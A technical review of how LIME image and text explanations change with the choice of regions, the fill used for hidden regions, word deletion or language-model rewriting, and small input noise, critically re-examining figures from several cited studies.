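These figures come from the paper's results table. Telnoff and colleagues misquote it in their discussion, where they give the 4×4 grid a deletion score of 0.389 and suggest that coarse cells mix important content with background. The score in the table is 0.126, much closer to SLIC's 0.089. They also swap the deletion scores of Quickshift and SLIC.

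Quickshift, LIME's default method of dividing an image, produced rankings of the regions on these pages that were barely better than random and changed a great deal from run to run. Its deletion score is the second best in the table, but this is not evidence of a good ranking, because its insertion score is almost identical. Blacking out the regions in any order would have reduced the network's confidence about as fast.

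This problem doesn't show up in R-squared. Quickshift's value of 0.389 is higher than SLIC's and those of four of the divisions that use text boxes. Chance may account for part of that value. The noise experiment on digits showed that a surrogate with many features can match some of the variation in the outputs even if the features are useless, and Quickshift may have produced hundreds of regions. Similarly, across the three finest grids, from 10×10 to 30×10, R-squared rises from 0.244 to 0.285 while repeatability and the difference between insertion and deletion fall.

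The text boxes with the 1×1 grid have the highest R-squared, yet their ranking looks worse than random. The size of the background region could explain this. Suppose the background covers three quarters of the page, LIME ranks it first, and the curves plot confidence against the share of the page that is hidden. Deleting the background then takes confidence from perhaps 0.9 to nearly zero in one long step, which gives an area under the curve of about 0.34. In the insertion test, confidence stays near zero until the background is back and rises only over the last quarter, for a score of about 0.19. The actual scores are 0.359 for deletion and 0.179 for insertion. If this explanation is right, the scores reflect the size of one region and depend little on the order of the others. Insertion and deletion scores are therefore safest for comparing rankings of the same regions, and less reliable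 for comparing different ways of dividing the page.

### The number of regions or their meaning

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations are more stable when the regions match the structure of the document. They also point out that such regions are often fewer, so the surrogate has fewer weights to estimate. At least for repeatability, their results give more support to the smaller number of weights as the cause than to the match with document structure.

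The most repeatable division is the 4×4 grid, which has only 16 regions and cuts arbitrarily through words and tables. Adding the text boxes to this grid makes the regions more meaningful but also more numerous, and repeatability drops from 0.975 to 0.843. Finer grids around the same boxes lower it further, to 0.615, although the text regions are just as meaningful. Once the grid reaches 10×10, the explanations are less repeatable than those using SLIC regions. When the researchers plotted individual pages, repeatability also fell as the number of regions rose.

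Spearman correlation itself may contribute to this, along with the larger number of weights to estimate. A fine grid has many blank cells whose true weights are close to zero, so their estimated order is random. Reordering these cells lowers the correlation even if the top five regions never change. The top regions may therefore be stable despite a correlation of 0.615 over several hundred regions, but the researchers don't report them separately.

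The kernel probably doesn't explain the trend. In the formula that Telnoff and colleagues use, the closeness weight falls with the square root of the number of hidden regions. With 16 regions, a page with six hidden gets twice the weight of one with ten hidden. With 100 regions, a page with 45 hidden gets twice the weight of one with 55 hidden, and such pages are as typical as those with six and ten hidden out of 16. The fixed kernel width therefore has much the same effect on coarse and fine divisions.

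Meaning seems to matter more for what the ranking contains. The text boxes score better than the 4×4 grid on both insertion and deletion, though they are slightly less repeatable. This fits the idea that the network relies on particular pieces of text. But if only the boxes are features, the rest of the page presumably stays visible in every perturbation, and the network may recognize such pages more easily than half-black ones.

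A fairer test would keep the number and size of the boxes but move them to random places on the page. If repeatability stayed at 0.933, the boxes' match with the text would not be responsible for it, but a fall in the difference between insertion and deletion would show that the match was responsible for that difference.

### The identification code that SLIC missed

The choice of regions can determine whether an explanation reveals a fault in the model. Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that is typical of their category. Earlier researchers cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks relied on this code instead of the document's content in 25% to 50% of predictions, and that obscuring the code substantially reduced accuracy. They also found that standard LIME explanations did not reveal the problem.

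Telnoff and colleagues checked the explanations of 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, the code ranked first on 15 pages. With SLIC, it was among the top five regions on only five of those 15. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. Someone looking only at the highlighted regions would have discovered the shortcut in the text-box explanations and probably missed it in most of the SLIC ones.

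The researchers think SLIC's regions are too coarse, so the code merges with the background and its importance is diluted. But a rank of 71 requires at least 71 regions on the page, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Merging also wouldn't necessarily lower the weight. Hiding a large region that contains the code hides the code as completely as blacking out a small box around it, so the weight would fall only if the rest of the region counted against the category.

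A boundary that cuts through the code is a more likely cause. If the network needs the whole code, the superpixels that share it get much smaller weights, as with the shape detector. With so many regions, sampling noise can easily push these weights down the ranking. The code can also lose influence when about half of the page is black, because the network may no longer recognize the document.

The comparison also favours text boxes because the researchers selected the 15 pages on which that method had ranked the code first. They don't report how often SLIC ranked it first when text boxes did not. Rankings vary from run to run, so selecting pages where one method succeeded tends to make that method look better than its rival. Still, the gap between first place and 39th is too large to dismiss, especially since other researchers had already shown that the codes matter. Blacking out only the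 code on each of the 60 pages and recording the change in the prediction would show which explanations were right.

### Photographs cut into 49 regions

In the document study, the number of regions varied along with their shape. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, held the number roughly constant by comparing a 7×7 grid with SLIC started from 49 centres. They combined each with different ways to sample perturbations, smooth region edges and calculate weights.

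The classifiers were AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The experiment covered more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs, one from each category of ImageNet, a standard image collection. It needed almost a billion model outputs.

Four of the weight formulas worked with every sampling method. LIME fits a linear surrogate, here without closeness weights. SHAP uses KernelSHAP's weighting. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) takes the average output when a region is visible, and PDA (prediction difference analysis) takes the original output minus the average output when the region is hidden.

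Smoothing, which comes from RISE, makes the replacement colour fade out near a region's border instead of stopping at a sharp edge. Each pixel then gets its own weight, an average of the weights of the regions that hide it, weighted by how strongly each region does so. Without smoothing, all the pixels in a region share one weight.

The researchers scored each explanation by hiding the photograph's pixels in steps, first in a run that started with the least important pixels and then in one that started with the most important. The score is the average confidence in the first run minus the average in the second, in percentage points. The last column of the document table shows the same kind of difference, since hiding the least important parts first is insertion in reverse. The table below gives averages over all classifiers and sampling methods, with Gaussian smoothing.

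| Regions | Weights per | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid | Region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| 7×7 grid | Pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one weight per region, replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points. This is better evidence for the importance of shape than the document study, because the number of regions hardly changes. The four formulas differ by only 0.9 to 1.3 points within a row. But with one weight per pixel, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as the choice of formula.

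Sampling had a much larger effect than either. When each region was hidden with probability 1/2, LIME's score was 6.8 with 50 perturbations, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. At 400 perturbations, switching to a scheme like KernelSHAP's default, which starts with nearly full and nearly empty images, lowered the score to 15.6. Telnoff and colleagues call the division of the image the dominant factor in LIME's repeatability, but they varied only the division and the number of perturbations. Pihlgren and Främling measured the quality of the ranking, not its repeatability, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that changing the regions won't fix an explanation based on too few perturbations.

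LIME's score of 6.8 probably comes from overfitting, since on a 7×7 grid its surrogate fits 49 weights and a constant to only 50 outputs. PDA and RISE only calculate averages, and both scored 16.0 with the same 50 perturbations.

In the formula that Pihlgren and Främling print for SHAP, the kernel multiplies the outputs and the on/off features but not the constant, whereas KernelSHAP's weighted regression multiplies all of them by the square root of the kernel. If the code follows the printed formula, the SHAP column shows results for a different method, and the finding that the choice of formula matters little applies mainly to the other three formulas.

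The researchers acknowledge that the score is a proxy. It shows whether an ordering of pixels matches the effect on the classifier of replacing them with the image's average colour. It does not account for the size of the weights, and nobody knows how well it predicts whether people find an explanation useful. The researchers also doubt that such scores can compare explanations of different kinds, such as large highlighted regions and smooth heat maps, because people may read them differently.

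SLIC beat the grid on photographs, but on scanned pages the 4×4 grid beat SLIC by 0.463 to 0.285. The type of image may explain this, since SLIC follows the outlines of objects better than those of text blocks. However, on the scanned pages the grid had 16 regions and SLIC had more than 70, so the comparison can't show whether SLIC's shapes are worse for documents than square cells of the same size.

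### Regions shaped like objects

If outlines matter, regions that follow them exactly should work even better. Schallner and colleagues reported an early result of this kind for a network that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They marked the parasite by hand in each image and measured its overlap with LIME's top superpixel, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Over 85 correctly classified infected cells, the overlap averaged 0.52 with Quickshift's default settings, 0.89 with adjusted Quickshift settings, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact Watershed, which grows compact regions from evenly spread starting points.

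They had adjusted the settings to maximize this overlap, so the high values partly reflect how closely superpixels can be made to fit a parasite. The measure is also valid only if the network's prediction depends on the parasite. If the prediction depended on something else in the image, the explanation with the best overlap would be the most misleading.

A person can also draw the regions. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built LIMEcraft, a tool that lets users outline an object before an algorithm divides the inside and the outside separately. In one image of a skin lesion, ordinary LIME put parts of the lesion and healthy skin into the same superpixel. In another, it divided the lesion into only two pieces but the rest of the image into many small ones. Twenty people who tried both tools rated LIMEcraft's boundaries higher. But Hryniewska and colleagues warn that a user who doesn't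 notice a lesion won't outline it. The user's expectations can therefore affect the explanation through the choice of features.

Neural networks trained to outline objects can replace the person who divides a photograph into regions. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2025) introduces DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from SAM (Segment Anything Model), a large network that outlines almost any object in a photograph. SAM's outlines often overlap. For example, it may outline both an aeroplane and its wing. DSEG-LIME arranges the outlines in a tree with whole objects at the top and their parts below, removes very small outlines, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region. It first explains the prediction using only the top level. If the user wants more detail, it splits the most important objects into their parts and runs LIME again.

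The researchers compared SAM with SLIC, Quickshift and two other conventional algorithms on 100 images, using 256 perturbations per image. They adjusted the conventional algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, an average of about 21 per image. Each explanation highlighted up to three regions. The deletion check is the number of images whose predicted class changed when those regions were hidden. The preservation check is the number whose predicted class stayed the same when only those regions were kept. The results below are for standard LIME and the network EfficientNetB4.

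| Source of the regions | Deletion check | Preservation check | Share of image highlighted | Variation between runs | Viewers' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 0.010 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 0.011 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 2.59 |

The variation between runs is the standard deviation of a region's weight over 16 runs, averaged over the regions. It is nearly the same for all five algorithms. With the network ResNet-101, the weights of SAM's regions varied slightly more than those of the other algorithms, at 0.021 compared with 0.018 to 0.019. The large differences in repeatability between divisions of scanned pages thus almost disappear when the number of regions is similar, which supports the view that the number of regions caused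 most of them. However, the repeatability measure for scanned pages compares rankings, while this one compares the weights themselves.

SAM's clearest advantage is in the deletion check. Hiding its regions changed the prediction for 72 of the 100 images, compared with 39 for SLIC, although SAM's regions covered only slightly more of the image. In the preservation check, SAM did about as well as SLIC and slightly worse than Watershed. This pattern makes sense if several parts of an object often support the prediction at once. Hiding SAM's single region removes all of those parts. A conventional algorithm cuts the object into pieces, and if LIME highlights only three of them, the network may still recognize the object from the rest.

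When DSEG-LIME split the main objects into parts, its score fell from 72 to 45 in the deletion check and from 77 to 63 in the preservation check, where SLIC scored 74. SAM's lead over SLIC in the deletion check also depended on the classifier. It was 33 images for EfficientNetB4, 16 for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt. In a test that hid regions one after another until the prediction changed, standard LIME scored 1.12 with SAM's regions and 0.81 with SLIC's, where lower is better. Three variants of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with the same SAM regions, and Knab and colleagues don't explain the gap.

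SAM can also fail to divide an image. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the whole image as one region, so LIME had no separate regions to compare. SLIC did divide the photograph, and LIME produced an explanation from its regions.

The 87 viewers each judged 20 images and chose SAM's explanation as the best in 1,042 of 1,740 cases. However, they were asked which highlighted image best explained the predicted concept, and a cleanly outlined gorilla does that well even if the network used only part of the gorilla. Knab and colleagues show why this matters with an image of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 classified as a zebra. With whole objects as regions, the explanation highlighted the entire animal, which doesn't show why the network classified it as a zebra rather than a horse, whereas with parts as regions, it highlighted the striped areas.

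## What takes the place of a hidden image region or a deleted word

LIME hides all the pixels in an image region together and has to replace them with something, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. A text classifier accepts a text with words deleted, but the remaining words may no longer form a sentence. Changing the replacement changes what the explanation's weights measure, even if the regions or words, the model and the prediction stay the same.

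### How the fill enters the weight

The effect is easiest to see in a model that is a weighted sum of pixel values. In Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, each pixel then contributes its weight times the difference between its original value and its fill. Suppose a region of 50 pixels shows snow with an average brightness of 0.9, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the model gives each pixel a weight of 0.01.

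| Fill | Brightness of the fill | Weight of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The region's own average | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| White | 1 | −0.05 |

All four weights are correct, but each is relative to a different replacement for the snow. The snow raises the output by 0.45 compared with darkness and lowers it slightly compared with pure white. LIME's default fill, the region's own average colour, gives a weight of exactly zero however much texture the snow has, because differences from an average add up to zero. A user who saw that zero would conclude that the region doesn't matter to the model.

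A black fill has the same problem with dark regions. Garreau and Mardaoui used a black fill to explain a model with large pixel weights in the lower right corner of a handwritten digit image. One region there contained only black pixels, so hiding it changed nothing and its weight in the explanation was zero.

Non-linear models are affected too. In the earlier shape-detector example, the shape may lie inside one region whose average is also bright enough to trigger the detector. Filling that region with its average then leaves the detector on, so the only region that matters gets a weight of zero.

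### Mean colour and black on the same photograph

Sokol and Flach show how much the fill can matter, using a photograph that a neural network classifies as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They hid all the regions except one. The probability was still 77% when they filled each hidden region with its own mean colour, but it fell to 9% when they used black. A surrogate that matched the network on both the original and the altered photograph would have to give the hidden regions weights that add up to 0.06 with mean colours and 0.74 with black.

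*Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024), the published version of the work, repeats the test with 11 regions. The probability is 84% for the original image, 78% when the hidden regions are filled with mean colours, 56% when each gets its own random colour, and 15% when they are black.

Mean colour removes so little because a region of nearly uniform colour, such as snow or a blurred background, barely changes. Small patches also resemble a low-resolution photograph, in which the dog may still be recognizable. Region boundaries often follow the edges of objects, so patches of different colours can trace the dog's outline. Random colours destroy the original colours but keep these boundaries. The 56% therefore suggests that the outlines and the one visible region were enough for the network to favour "Eskimo dog".

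To see whether this holds more widely, Sokol and Flach took 100 photographs from ImageNet and divided each into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. They tried eight fills, with 20 random patterns for each number of hidden regions, from none to all. The published version uses eleven fills and 100 patterns. They measured the squared difference between the probability of the original top class before and after hiding, so a small value means that the network still recognizes the image. For the dog in the published version, the value is 0.004 with mean colours, 0.08 with random colours and 0.48 with black.

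Sokol and Flach show their results only as curves. Mean colour had the lowest error, and the gap between it and the other fills grew as the regions became smaller and more uniform. Black, white, red, green, blue and pink gave almost indistinguishable errors. Patches of different random colours had only negligibly lower errors than a single colour, so outlines matter less than they appear to in the dog photograph.

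These curves are averages over many images, so a particular colour may still be a bad choice for a particular photograph. For example, a classifier may mistake a blue patch for water or sky. Sokol and Flach consider the choice of a neutral colour an open question.

They also question a well-known demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME showed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs. Replacing snow with its mean colour leaves off-white patches that still look like snow. This should make LIME underestimate the snow's importance, but LIME highlighted the snow anyway. The objection is more worrying when LIME assigns no importance to a uniform background.

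### Filling the gap with plausible scenery

A large drop in probability after a region is filled could have either of two causes. The fill may have removed information the network uses, or it may have produced an image unlike anything in the training data. Inpainting, in which a neural network fills the gap with plausible content, is meant to avoid the second problem.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, introduced LIME-G, which fills hidden regions using an inpainting network called DeepFill. They compared it with a version of LIME that fills the regions with uniform grey. In one example, a classifier's probability for a photograph of a freight car fell from 0.832 to 0.003 when parts of the background were greyed out, even though the car was still visible. LIME would attribute this drop to the missing background,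 but the grey patches probably caused it.

Grey patches can lead a classifier to label an image as an object it doesn't show. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 perturbed images from 200 photographs and found that the classifier's top label for about a fifth of the grey-filled ones was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

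Inpainting also removes objects fairly well. A classifier recognized 92.3% of 1,000 original bird photographs. With the bird hidden, it still recognized 26.4% with a blurred copy as the fill, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Noise did better than inpainting in this test, so the reason to prefer inpainting must be that it avoids false drops.

LIME-G's explanations were somewhat better than LIME's on two of three measures. Its highlighted areas missed the labelled object in 26.6% of photographs, compared with 28.1% for LIME, and its deletion score was 0.117, compared with 0.136 for LIME (lower is better). The two methods had about the same saliency score.

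The difference in repeatability was larger. Agarwal and Nguyen explained each of 1,000 photographs five times, with 500 new perturbations per run. With 50 regions, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.57 for LIME and 0.67 for LIME-G. With 150 regions, it fell to 0.16 for LIME and 0.38 for LIME-G. They attribute LIME's low correlations to grey-filled images that get a probability near zero whichever regions are hidden, which leaves the surrogate little to learn from.

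### A better inpainting network

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaced DeepFill with a newer network, LaMa, and called the method LILI. It also widened each hidden area by a few pixels, because slivers of an object often stay visible at a region's boundary. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa used these slivers to paint the hidden rose hips back in. With the area widened by eight pixels, it painted background instead.

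As part of their argument against plain fills, they tried eight on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black, the region's mean colour, the mean of the whole image and the mean of the neighbouring regions. None of the eight put the plaster first in LIME's ranking, but LILI did. They chose this image because default LIME fails on it, so it shows that all eight fills can fail on the same image, but not how often that happens.

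The table compares the three methods on ImageNet photographs. LIME uses its default mean-colour fill. LIME-G and LILI widen the hidden areas by five pixels for every measure except distance from real images, for which the paper gives no width.

| Method | Distance from real images | Saliency score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
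| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.65 | 0.723 | 9.0 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.73 | 0.852 | 12.4 |

The distance from real images is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a neural network computes for real and perturbed images. A lower distance means more realistic images. By this measure, LILI's images are by far the most realistic, and LIME-G's are less realistic than those filled with plain patches of mean colour. But a fill that removed nothing would also have a distance close to zero, because the perturbed images would be copies of real ones. The distance therefore has to be considered together with evidence that the object has gone.

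For the saliency score, one crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the top regions, enlarges it and asks the classifier for the probability $p$ of the original class. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the image, the score is

$$s=\log(\max(a,0.05))-\log p.$$

Lower scores are better, and a small rectangle that the classifier still recognizes scores low. LILI did best with a widening of three pixels, averaging −1.82. This was 0.19 lower than LIME's average, equivalent to a rectangle about 17% smaller at the same probability. But Lindl and colleagues found the best width on the same 100 photographs. With eight pixels, LILI scored slightly worse than LIME-G, so the results are modest evidence that LILI's explanations are better.

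Kendall's W measures the agreement between ten runs on each of 100 photographs. Each run ranks the ten regions with the largest average weights, ignoring signs, and a region's total is the sum of its ranks over the runs. The totals are 10, 20 and so on up to 100 if all runs agree, and all close to 55 if the rankings are unrelated. W is the variance of the totals divided by the variance they would have under full agreement. With ten runs, the average Spearman correlation between two runs is $(10W-1)/9$, or about 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G.

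### Why a more plausible fill can be less repeatable

Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower agreement. A widened area overlaps neighbouring regions, so hiding one region also changes part of another. An inpainting network also fills a region differently depending on what else is hidden, whereas mean colour is always the same.

With inpainting, the effect of hiding one region can depend on which others are hidden. For example, if an object covers regions A and B, a plain fill removes half of the evidence for the object with each region. An inpainting network can restore either half from the other, so it removes the object only when both regions are hidden.

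| Visible regions | Output with a plain fill | Output with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all four patterns count equally, each region has a weight of 0.4 with either fill. With the plain fill, the surrogate matches every output, so it gets the same weights from any sample sufficient to estimate them. With inpainting, the surrogate is off by 0.2 on every pattern. These errors don't cancel exactly in a random sample, so the weights vary from run to run.

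This doesn't explain why Agarwal and Nguyen found inpainting more repeatable than LIME while Lindl and colleagues found it less repeatable. The studies differ in their classifiers, in how they form regions and in how they measure agreement. The plain fill probably matters too, because grey patches often pushed the probability to nearly zero, whereas mean colours leave much of the photograph recognizable. A classifier may respond almost additively to such mild changes, which a linear surrogate can fit well. If so, LIME's high agreement of 0.889 comes partly from the same incomplete removal that kept the Eskimo dog at 77%. Running LIME with both grey and mean-colour fills on the same photographs would test this.

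Good inpainting gives a more useful comparison than a black fill because it shows roughly what happens when the object is absent, rather than when a black patch covers it. The comparison still depends on the inpainting network. If the network can reconstruct a region from its surroundings, hiding that region changes little, and the region's weight will be small even if the classifier relies on it.

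### Deleting words

LIME can delete a word from a text without putting anything in its place, but the deletion can change how the model represents the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau study classifiers that use TF-IDF, which gives each word a value that is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. The version they analyse scales the values in each text so that their squares add up to 1. If a text has 16 words with equal values, each value is 0.25. Deleting 12 of the words raises the other four values to 0.5 each.

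LIME's weights include this side effect. For a classifier that is a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, Mardaoui and Garreau estimate that a word's weight is about 1.36 times its contribution in the full text. Their estimate closely matched 100 runs of default LIME on a text with 29 distinct words. The factor is about the same for every word, so it has little influence on the ranking, but it makes the weights a poor guide to the size of each word's effect.

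Modern classifiers read words in order, so broken grammar may affect them more. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that a classifier trained on natural sentences is unreliable on fragments such as "movie bad", which can result from deleting words in "The movie was bad". The problem is most obvious when the classifier judges grammar, because almost any deletion can make a sentence ungrammatical.

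### Words, phrases or sentences

Deleting larger units leaves more natural text, but it also changes the weights. Mardaoui and Garreau derive LIME's weights for a model that outputs 1 only if $p$ particular words are all present. With many distinct words and a wide kernel, their result simplifies to

$$w\approx 6\left(\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{p+2}\right)=\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

for each of the $p$ words. A single word gets 1, two words get 0.5 each, three get 0.3 each and four get 0.2 each. If a four-word phrase matters only as a whole, its words therefore have a total weight of 0.8, while the phrase as a single unit would have 1.

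Treating a phrase as one unit can also change the weight of a word outside it. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for each model, so the formula gives "food" about 0.7 and the other two words 0.2 each. If "about everything" is a single unit, it and "food" get 0.5 each. The weights are equal because either unit alone now makes the model output 1, and LIME deletes both equally often.

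Default LIME treats a repeated word as one feature, so the two uses of "not" in "not funny, and not short either" share one weight, although they may have opposite effects on a classifier. Treating each occurrence as a separate feature would give each its own weight, but there would be more weights to estimate.

At the other extreme, each feature can be a whole sentence. A review of eight sentences has only 256 on/off patterns, far fewer than LIME's usual 5,000 perturbations, so you could evaluate all of them and eliminate sampling noise. The remaining text would mostly be grammatical, but you can't tell from a sentence's weight which of its words mattered. A practical compromise is to explain the sentences first and then divide only the most important ones into phrases or words.

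Mihaila and colleagues discuss methods that delete phrases or use a sentence's grammatical structure to decide what to delete together. They accept that these methods help in specific settings, but object that most need extra linguistic tools and still delete text instead of replacing it.

### Rewriting the sentence with a language model

LIME-LLM keeps words as the units but uses a large language model to replace them. For each on/off pattern, the language model must write one new sentence that copies the words that are on and replaces those that are off. Earlier methods let the language model paraphrase freely, which can change several things at once and make it hard to tell which word caused a change in the output.

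LIME-LLM uses only 20 sentences per explanation. In half of them, the language model chooses replacements meant to preserve the predicted class. In the other half, it chooses replacements meant to change the class, and the method favors replacing words expected to be important. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

Switching a word "off" is therefore very different from deleting it. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "The film was" 0.55, "The film was fine" 0.70 and "The film was awful" 0.05. The effect of "great" is then 0.40 if the word is deleted, 0.25 if it is replaced with "fine" and 0.90 if it is replaced with "awful". LIME-LLM mixes comparisons like the last two, so the size of a weight depends on how much the language model's rewrites change the meaning of the sentence.

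Mihaila and colleagues tested the method with BERT classifiers on 50 sentences each from SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (social media posts) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not). People had marked the words that justified each label. The table shows the ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a marked word has a higher weight than an unmarked one. A random ranking scores 0.5.

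| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrasing) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on every dataset, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME. But LIME's scores are suspiciously low. On CoLA, reversing its ranking would give 0.745, which is higher than any method's score in the table.

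A reversed sign could explain this. By default, LIME's code explains class 1, which is usually "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. The test used only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, but an even mix of positive and negative sentences from SST-2. Explaining class 1 every time would reverse all the rankings on CoLA and HateXplain and half of them on SST-2, which fits the three scores. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't specify which class LIME explained. Until someone rules it out, the comparison with SHAP and integrated gradients is more informative. The lead over the better of those two is 0.02 to 0.05.

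Explanations also score higher on this measure when they agree with people, who may not rely on the same words as the classifier. A language model that has learned which words people find offensive could bias the explanation towards those words through its choice of replacements. A stricter test would use a classifier trained to rely on an irrelevant word and check whether LIME-LLM identifies it.

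The surrogate is fitted to only 20 sentences, but a sentence with 25 distinct words requires 26 coefficients, so the fit depends heavily on the penalty on the weights. The method hasn't been tested on long documents, where this problem would be worse.

LIME-LLM's explanations also change with the language model that writes the replacements, even though the classifier and its predictions stay the same. The scores in the table are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, the HateXplain score falls to 0.550, below integrated gradients, and with Gemini 3 Flash it rises to 0.659. Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with 30 random seeds but give only one score per dataset for LIME-LLM, so it is unclear how much its explanations would change if the same language model wrote the replacements again.

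## Small noise added to the input

Input noise, such as faint grain in a photograph or a small error in a person's recorded income, can change an explanation while the prediction stays almost the same. The noise can alter the interpretable features as well as the model's input. Running LIME a second time also draws new perturbations, which can change the explanation too.

### A digit with added noise

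*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports an early test on a CNN that recognizes MNIST digits. They made three altered copies of one digit by adding Gaussian noise, then explained the CNN's prediction for each version. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, most of all for LIME and for occlusion, a method that hides one small part of the image at a time and records the change in the output. In a similar comparison in their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the noise changed the probability by at most 0.0001.

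To measure the effect, they look for the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is an altered one, $e(x)$ is the explanation as a list of weights, and the bars stand for Euclidean distance. If the input moves by 0.5 and the weights move by 2, the ratio is 4. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let each pixel or column change by up to 0.1. They call the result a local Lipschitz estimate, after the Lipschitz condition, which also appeared in the theorem about CENs.

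Gradient methods can't find this maximum because LIME's sampling and regression don't provide a gradient. The search instead used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, each search tried only 40 inputs for them, compared with 200 for the other methods. The true maximum may be higher than the largest ratio found.

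For one image of a 7, a poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reports ratios of 6.23 for LIME, 1.66 for occlusion, and between 0.91 and 1.45 for four methods that trace the output back through the network. Explanations from these four methods can change too. An alteration found by a search changed a network's probability for a photograph of a bull mastiff from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but made the map of the network's gradients look remarkably different.

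Either LIME or SHAP can be the less stable method on tabular data. For one example from the Boston housing data, with a random forest as the model, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* reports a ratio of 18.17 for LIME and 6.98 for SHAP, where higher means less stable. Most columns in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, are categories, so the paper compares pairs of similar real records instead of adding noise. With logistic regression as the model, the worst pair had a ratio of 0.67 for LIME and 3.63 for SHAP. All four numbers describe single examples, not averages.

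### Other influences on the ratio

The ratio depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all of a method's weights by ten would make its ratio ten times as high without changing the ranking of the features. Neither paper mentions putting the methods on a common scale before comparing them.

Comparing explanations pixel by pixel also puts LIME at a disadvantage on images, because LIME gives every pixel in a region the same weight. If the weight of a 49-pixel region, a sixteenth of an MNIST image, changes by 0.1, the distance between the two pixel maps is $\sqrt{49}\times0.1=0.7$.

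Sampling noise also raises the ratio. The companion paper used only 100 perturbations for LIME and SHAP, and neither paper mentions using the same random draw for both inputs. Suppose the explanations from two runs on the same image differ by 0.05 by chance. If the altered image is at a distance of 0.01 from the original, the ratio is 5 even if the alteration had no effect. At a distance of 0.005, the ratio is 10. A search for the largest ratio will tend to find such cases.

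### When the noise changes the features

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's sensitivity to its sparse, superpixel-based explanations, but they don't test this. The claim is plausible because superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour, so noise in the colours can move the boundaries. The explanations of the original and noisy images then have different features, and "region 12" may cover different pixels in each.

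A model scores a strip of six pixels by adding up their contributions, which are 0.1 for each of the first three, 0.3 for the fourth and 0 for the last two. If the regions are pixels 1–3 and 4–6, each has a weight of 0.3. If noise then moves the boundary by one pixel without noticeably changing any contribution, pixels 1–4 have a weight of 0.6 and pixels 5–6 have 0. If you compared the first region with the new first region, and the second with the new second, you would conclude that the first had doubled in importance and the second had become irrelevant.

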